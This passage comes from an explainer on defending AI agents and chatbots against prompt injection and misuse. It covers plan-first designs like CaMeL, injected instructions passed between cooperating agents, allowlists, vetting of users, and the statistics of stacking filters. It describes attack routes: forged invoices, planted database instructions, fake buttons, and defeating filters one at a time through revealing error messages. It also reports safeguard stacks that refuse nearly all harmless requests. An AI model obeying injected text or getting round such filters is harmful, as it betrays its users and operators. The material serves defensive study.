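Few attacks succeeded in later tests either, but many ordinary tasks can fail too. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that a version of CaMeL adapted to its test setup stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59 and let a few attacks through. A well-tuned version of CaMeL might complete more than 29, because the researchers had to adapt it themselves and had an interest in their own defence doing better.

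Much of the loss seems to come from the rules about data. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar result for another system that plans before it reads. Adding data-flow checks reduced successful attacks from four of 949 to none, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The checks rejected the plan in about half the trials, usually because it used text from an untrusted source in a sensitive action.

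Many useful tasks require an assistant to act on text that someone other than the user wrote. To pay a plumber's invoice, for example, it has to take the amount and account number from the invoice. A strict rule would block this payment, but loosening the rule would let the assistant pay a forged invoice. The system can ask the user each time, but Willison warns that people asked to approve too many actions start agreeing to everything.

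The checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 attempts, which may seem a small benefit for losing almost half the completed tasks. They probably prevent more than the benchmark suggests because it used fixed attacks, but these figures don't show how many more.

Writing a plan in advance makes tasks harder to complete, even without any rules about data, because the planning model has to write instructions for handling a document or a list of search results without reading them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with the policy checks switched off on 112 multi-step professional tasks, each divided among several cooperating agents. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to plan better without seeing the data,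 so this part of the loss may continue to shrink.

### Where the guarantee stops

The protection also had a gap when agents cooperated. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction and correctly treated it as data. A coordinating agent then included that data in a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and followed the instruction. The system as a whole departed from its plan even though each agent had kept to its own.

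The researchers call this boundary laundering. As happened with CSP, a trusted source passed on something that nobody had approved. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with separate copies of CaMeL, and never with the remedy. Nearly all the successful attacks without a defence were against two older models. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark can't show how much CaMeL would help that model against better attacks.

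CaMeL can leak information as well. Its interpreter may try again after it blocks an action, and whether it blocks can depend on private data. Each attempt can therefore reveal one bit, according to Garby and colleagues, and the software doesn't limit the number of attempts. An allowlist can become an oracle, just as the XSS Auditor did. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how information flows through it. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

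The approach becomes harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. A developer can write a rule for an instruction to send an email because its meaning is clear, but a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planning model prepared for many possible screens in advance. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Outsiders couldn't add steps to a plan, but a fake button could still mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch.

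### Formats, tools and addresses

Developers can get some of this protection from simpler allowlists. If an assistant that sorts a shop's emails can return only "order", "complaint" or "other", planted text can at worst make it mislabel an email. An allowlist gives less protection as it permits more kinds of output. A product based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 returns only certain kinds of result, such as a software vulnerability or a patch, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. That makes the product harder to use to carry out an attack, but attackers can still use a description of a vulnerability.

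A list of permitted tools works similarly. An assistant that can read a calendar but not send messages can't send the calendar to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers from companies and universities recommend such designs. They accept that these designs make an agent safer by removing its ability to do arbitrary tasks, which is much of what people want from an agent.

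An allowlist limits where an assistant can send data, but attackers may bypass it or misuse an address on it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that could let attackers obtain private data from the company's office assistant. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists a Content Security Policy (CSP) bypass among the techniques involved.

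Lists of tools and addresses also don't control where the details of an action come from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a software project she names. Because the agent may report issues, a list of tools would not stop it from taking the project's name from one of the PDFs. This could happen without an attacker, for instance if the agent mistook a table heading for the name. A rule that only the user may choose the project would prevent the error, and CaMeL's labels allow for such rules.

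### Why answers resist allowlisting

None of these methods works well for the answers a chatbot writes. If the answer to one question has 100 places where the model could choose between two equally good words, it has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, or about 10³⁰. A company could write 50 approved answers and have the model choose among them, which is reasonable for questions about a shop's opening hours, but the nurse who wanted a summary of her hospital's leaflet would get nothing useful.

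The operator could describe acceptable answers by a rule instead of listing them, for example by permitting only answers about gardening. But something then has to decide whether an answer about fertiliser is about gardening. *Environment Steering* (2026) distinguishes rules that code can check from rules that depend on meaning, in software that controls how agents use databases. Ordinary code can check whose record an answer came from, and it will give the same verdict every time. If the rule depends on what a text means, a language model may have to apply it, which reintroduces the model's uncertainty.

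An allowlist of subjects is a classifier that blocks any request it can't confidently place on the list. It should miss fewer forbidden requests but block more acceptable ones, and an attacker can still try to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. This may be a good tradeoff for a gardening company, whose customers lose little if its assistant won't help with a tax return, but a general assistant that blocked every unfamiliar subject would have few users.

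### Approving people

Even a filter that interpreted every request correctly couldn't tell from the text whether a request to test a software flaw came from the software's owner or from a thief. In such cases, a company can approve users instead. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026 for approved organisations whose work the filters on Fable 5.2 would block.

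Anthropic turned to vetting partly because its filters were not good enough. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an announcement about an earlier access scheme, said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards it would need, and that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. The scheme gave Mythos to organisations that look after critical software, and Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the scheme helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. If that figure is right, keeping such a model from everyone would have meant losing a considerable benefit.

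In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents them as a way to give defenders abilities that Anthropic's public models mostly block. The lowest level covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply with an identity document. The middle level is for organisations that test their own or their clients' systems with authorised attacks, which must show evidence such as professional certificates. The highest level covers tests of systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

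This allowlist has the same weakness as a list of trusted websites. An approved employee may be dishonest, or somebody may steal an approved account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the scheme, describes precautions against both. The middle level admits up to 75 users per organisation and the highest up to 25, and both require background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Members generally must let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

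The rules also cover boundary laundering by people. An approved security firm may use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff review the results and the client never communicates with the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would get the firm's permissions without being vetted.

Vetting also has false alarms, which shut out legitimate users rather than block harmless text. A capable tester who has no certificate, or whose firm is less than a year old, may not qualify for the middle level. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level in two days and for the middle level in two weeks, but heavy demand has made the latter slower. Someone responding to a break-in tonight can't wait that long. Approved users still run into some mistaken blocks, because Anthropic keeps filters in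 place at every level and combines its allowlist of people with a denylist of uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the vetting works. A thief with a stolen account would look like a legitimate member, and only Anthropic and some of its customers hold the records that might show the difference.

### Choosing a design

The table compares the main designs. It describes typical weaknesses, and a careful operator can reduce most of them.

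| Design | Typical misses | Typical false alarms | Upkeep | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword denylist | Anything reworded | Innocent uses of a listed word | New words after each attack | Blocking a few known terms |
| Learned classifier | New or disguised attacks | Harmless text that resembles harmful text | Retraining and fresh adaptive tests | Open conversation |
| List of trusted sites | Attacks through a listed site | Scripts from a new supplier | A review at every change | Pages with very few outside scripts |
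| Token for each script | Flaws inside trusted scripts | Older scripts without a token | Low after the initial rewriting | Most web applications |
| Fixed plan with data rules | False data within approved steps | Jobs that depend on what a document contains | Rules for every tool | Routine jobs with clearly defined tools |
| Fixed output format | A wrong but valid value | Answers that don't fit the format | Low | Sorting and extracting facts |
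| List of tools or addresses | Misuse of something on the list | Jobs that need anything else | A review for each new job | Assistants with one purpose |
| Vetted users | Insiders and stolen accounts | Qualified people without proof | Continuous checks | Specialist work whose purpose the text doesn't show |

Most operators need to prevent more than one kind of harm. The town council with 300 planning comments knows in advance that the assistant must open each comment, summarise it and save the result. A fixed plan would suit that job well, and no comment could make the assistant email anyone or delete a file. But a model would still have to read each comment to summarise it, so the planted request for weapons advice would set off the provider's safety filter.

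## When a second filter helps

The council's assistant would then have both the fixed plan, which limits what the assistant can do, and the filter, which limits the text that the model may read or write. Security engineers call this use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power plants, which need reliable equipment but also surveillance and emergency plans in case it fails.

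Companies that run language models often combine much more similar protections, such as two classifiers that check the same text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The value of a second filter depends on how the operator combines the two verdicts and how often both filters make the same mistake.

### Either may block, or both must agree

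Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

If either filter can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a harmless request must also pass both filters, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so false alarms rise from 5% to 9.75%. With n such filters, the miss rate is 0.1ⁿ and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so five filters would miss almost no harmful requests but block 23% of harmless ones.

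The operator can instead block a request only if both filters flag it. This blocks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests and lets 19% through, but it wrongly blocks only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless ones. A simple cascade works this way, because the second filter checks only the requests that the first one flags.

The difference is large when harm is rare. If ten of a million exchanges are harmful, one of these filters would catch nine of them and wrongly block about 50,000 harmless exchanges. If either of two filters can block an exchange, together they would catch 9.9 on average and wrongly block about 97,500. If both must agree, they would catch 8.1 on average and wrongly block about 2,500.

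Letting either of two filters block is like lowering the threshold of a single filter, and requiring both to agree is like raising it. A second filter is therefore worth adding only if the pair offers a better tradeoff between missed attacks and refusals than an operator could get by moving one filter's threshold. The probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined did so, letting fewer attacks through together than either did alone at the same refusal rate.

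### When both make the same mistake

Real filters are rarely independent. If they miss p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful requests, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the joint miss rate for independent filters. The second term corrects for ρ (rho), the correlation between the two filters' misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the filters always miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root converts ρ into a share of requests. It is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each filter's result varies from request to request.

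For two filters that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 3.6 percentage points to the joint miss rate, raising it from 1% to 4.6%. The same formula works for false alarms, with false-alarm rates in place of miss rates. The table uses a correlation of 0.4 for both kinds of mistake.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 5% |
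| Either may block, independent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either may block, correlated | 4.6% | 7.85% |
| Both must agree, independent | 19% | 0.25% |
| Both must agree, correlated | 15.4% | 2.15% |

Correlated errors make both arrangements behave more like a single filter. If either filter may block a request, overlapping false alarms are better than separate ones, because two filters that block the same harmless request do no more harm than one. In a cascade, overlapping false alarms are a problem, because the second filter is there to clear what the first wrongly flagged. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes this point about language models that check one another's work, and warns that a cascade cannot repair errors its models share.

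A second filter can also be useless when its misses are only moderately correlated with the first filter's. If one filter misses 5% and the other 20%, the correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

Two filters can make correlated mistakes without sharing any data or design, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard, and each filter independently misses a random half of those and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful requests. A quarter of the hard requests get past both filters, which is 5% of all harmful requests, five times the 1% we would expect if the filters' mistakes were uncorrelated.

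Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In a recent experiment with code written by language models, a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve, which would make a second model a less useful check over time.

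### Two judges, or a judge and some rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap for filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before they run. One filter was a list of 174 rules that search the action for text patterns. The other four were language models, or judges, that each gave a verdict. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked.

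| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The correlation between the two judges was about 0.43. One judge missed 59 actions. The other judge caught 30 of these and the rules caught 52, although the rules were slightly less accurate overall.

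Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of independent layers,

ln P / ln g

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and the judge were worth about 2.1 layers.

A second filter helped when it worked in a different way from the first. Both judges in the table were Claude models, but Yang also tried models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company, at least where there were reliable records of which model had answered.

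A filter's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it helped when added to other filters. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule list's miss rate by a fifth, but caught none of the bad actions that got past any group of three judges. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions, yet caught a few that got past three judges. A buyer should therefore ask how many of the existing filters' misses a new filter catches. Suppliers can't answer that without knowing which filters the buyer already has.

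The figures above count an action as caught if a filter referred it to a human reviewer. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% on that basis, but it would be 9.8% for an operator with nobody to review the referrals.

Adding the rules also increases false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and a DeepSeek judge each flagged 17, including six that both flagged. Together they would have flagged 28, or 11.4%. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so combining the rules with any one of them would produce nearly the sum of their separate false alarms.

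The good result for rules and judges deserves some caution because Yang found no correlation between them but could not establish that they were independent. The test actions came from the same project as the rules, and its developers had tuned the rules on one set of actions and added rules after failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of the bad actions in each of those sets, but 52.9% in a third set about subjects they did not cover. The rules and judges overlapped much more on another team's collection of risky commands, where every filter missed most cases.

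No attacker adapted to the filters in any of these tests. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules miss every such action, so the joint miss rate equals the judge's own.

### What it means to fail together

Attackers who adapt also complicate the idea of a joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused meanings of the term. Suppose two filters are both meant to block a certain question about poisons.

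1. An attacker can get the question past each filter separately, perhaps with different wording for each.

2. The same wording gets past both filters. The correlation formula describes this case.

3. An attacker gets an answer from the finished system with both filters running, which is what its operator cares about.

Even if an attacker can beat each of two filters separately, the same wording may not beat both, because each filter might catch the wording that beats the other. Testing known wordings against both filters doesn't show whether an attacker could beat the pair. An attacker who faces both can look for new wording, and a safeguard that changes the request also changes what the next one receives.

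Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, extra safety instructions, and a method that tries several altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

For the first meaning, the pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this overlap came from the questions, not from weaknesses the safeguards shared, because Vicuna answers some questions far more readily than others. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack succeeded on much the same questions, with a correlation of 0.62. A designer therefore could not use these correlations to decide which safeguards to combine.

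Under the second meaning, the number was even more misleading. On 800 shared prompts, two of the safeguards were perfectly correlated because neither blocked anything, while the guard model blocked 786.

The results for the finished system were discouraging. Each figure in the table comes from 300 attempts. The researchers also tested each safeguard alone, and the prediction is the number of questions that got past every safeguard in those tests.

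| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Prediction from separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | |
| All seven | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% | |
| The other six together | 57% | 47% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model stopped two more attacks out of 300, which could easily be chance. Without the guard model, the six together did better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of that predicted from testing each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member.

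An operator may need more than the guard model. It admitted 3% of attacks of the first kind but 19% of a second kind, which succeeded only 22% of the time against the bare model. The extra safety instructions hadn't helped against the first attack, but they cut the second's success rate to 7%. Each safeguard was strong against the attack that the other handled poorly, which is the study's best argument for layering them. However, the published results for combinations come from the first attack, so they don't show whether the pair would have resisted both.

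The seven safeguards together also refused most of the harmless requests in two test sets. The first set had 100 requests written to resemble harmful ones. The bare model refused 8 of them, the guard model's system refused 26, and the system with all seven safeguards refused 83. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the requests, so the combined system was expected to refuse 60. It refused another 23 probably because some safeguards rewrite the request or the instructions, and others then process the altered version. In the second set, the combined system refused 398 of 400 requests.

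The researchers chose Vicuna because attacks on it succeed easily, and joint failures can't be studied in a system that hardly ever fails. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, another small model from 2023, which refused half of the 100 harmless requests even without safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it resisted all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request. These rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems. But if safeguards interact this strongly around a small model, a company has good reason to test its finished system with attacks instead of estimating its safety by multiplying the scores of its parts.

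### Anthropic's cascade

In a cascade, an attack that the first filter misses never reaches the second. Anthropic limits this weakness by setting the first filter's threshold very low. In an early version with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant sending about 10% of all traffic to the second.

If the first filter misses 1% of attacks, the second misses 10%, and the two are independent, a cascade of them misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9%. That is barely worse than the second filter alone and much better than the 19% in the earlier example. The first filter's many false alarms use computing time but don't cause refusals. Anthropic compares the process to referring a customer to a manager.

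In the final version, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges and flagged the rest, or 0.05% of all traffic.

A cascade's total compute is c₁ + qc₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each filter would use if it ran on everything, and q is the share that goes to the second filter. In the early version, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and q was about 0.1. The first stage therefore used roughly three quarters of the total compute, which explains why replacing it with a probe that uses almost none reduced the total so much.

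The final version also averages the two filters' scores instead of requiring both to flag an exchange. Suppose a score above zero leads to a block, and the probe gives +4 while the classifier gives −2. The weighted average is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.3, so the system blocks the exchange. A strict cascade would have let it through because the classifier did not flag it.

Yang's results suggest that a probe should complement a classifier better than a second classifier would, because it works differently. Scores from Anthropic's probe and classifier were less similar than scores from its two classifiers, which fits this. But that comparison measures how similarly the filters ranked attacks, not how often both missed the same one, so nobody can use it in the formula to calculate a joint miss rate.

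Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment casts doubt on this, because attacks aimed at their probe got past it every time. But their probe used one layer of a small model, while Anthropic's uses every layer of a much larger one and has a classifier behind it. The 1,700 hours people spent attacking the complete cascade are better evidence of its strength than either probe's results alone.

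### Making attacks slower and riskier

Miss rates don't measure how much work an attacker has to do. Suppose one in 100 versions of a request gets past each of two independent filters. An attacker who learns only whether the request failed would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to find a version that passes both. If the error message shows which filter fired, the attacker may be able to get past one filter at a time, in about 200 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards this way. An operator who adds a filter should therefore make its blocks look the same as those of the existing filters.

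Anthropic relies on this kind of argument for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* says that its classifiers make successful bypasses take a lot of effort to produce, and that its other layers limit the damage from those that succeed. Anthropic's June statement cites thousands of hours of testing before launch, but this is evidence about the whole system, so it can't show how much each layer contributed.

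Failed attempts also give the company chances to notice the attacker. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past a filter that blocks 99% of them. If a monitoring system had a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one of the 69. The company could then close the account.

Monitoring and account checks are probably more independent of a text classifier than a second classifier would be. Disguised wording may fool both classifiers, but it doesn't hide an unusual pattern of requests or replace the identity documents that a vetting scheme requires. But monitoring lets the first harmful answer through, so it is most useful as a second layer against long campaigns.

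Customers lose some privacy with this layer. Closing an honest customer's account by mistake also harms them far more than blocking one answer, so the company needs stronger evidence before it closes an account.

### More false alarms and more to attack

A second filter that can block on its own has the same drawback as a lower threshold. When harm is rare, it interrupts many harmless exchanges for each extra harmful one it stops.

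Operators can reduce false alarms after launch, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. The system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

Each filter also gives attackers another program to study and trigger. If either of two filters can block content on its own, an attacker can cause a false alarm by triggering only the more sensitive one, but has to get past both to deliver harmful content. A strict cascade, in which the second filter runs only if the first fires and both must fire to block, makes false alarms harder to induce and bypasses easier. It may also leak slightly more information, because a pause while the second filter runs can reveal that the first one fired.

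The choice therefore depends partly on who is likely to attack. The bigger threat to a public chatbot is users who want forbidden answers, but for a malware scanner it is files that stop the scan, so the scanner would be safer if a second check had to confirm a block. Requiring confirmation would not help the town council much, because a second classifier would probably flag the planted comment too, and the job would still stop.
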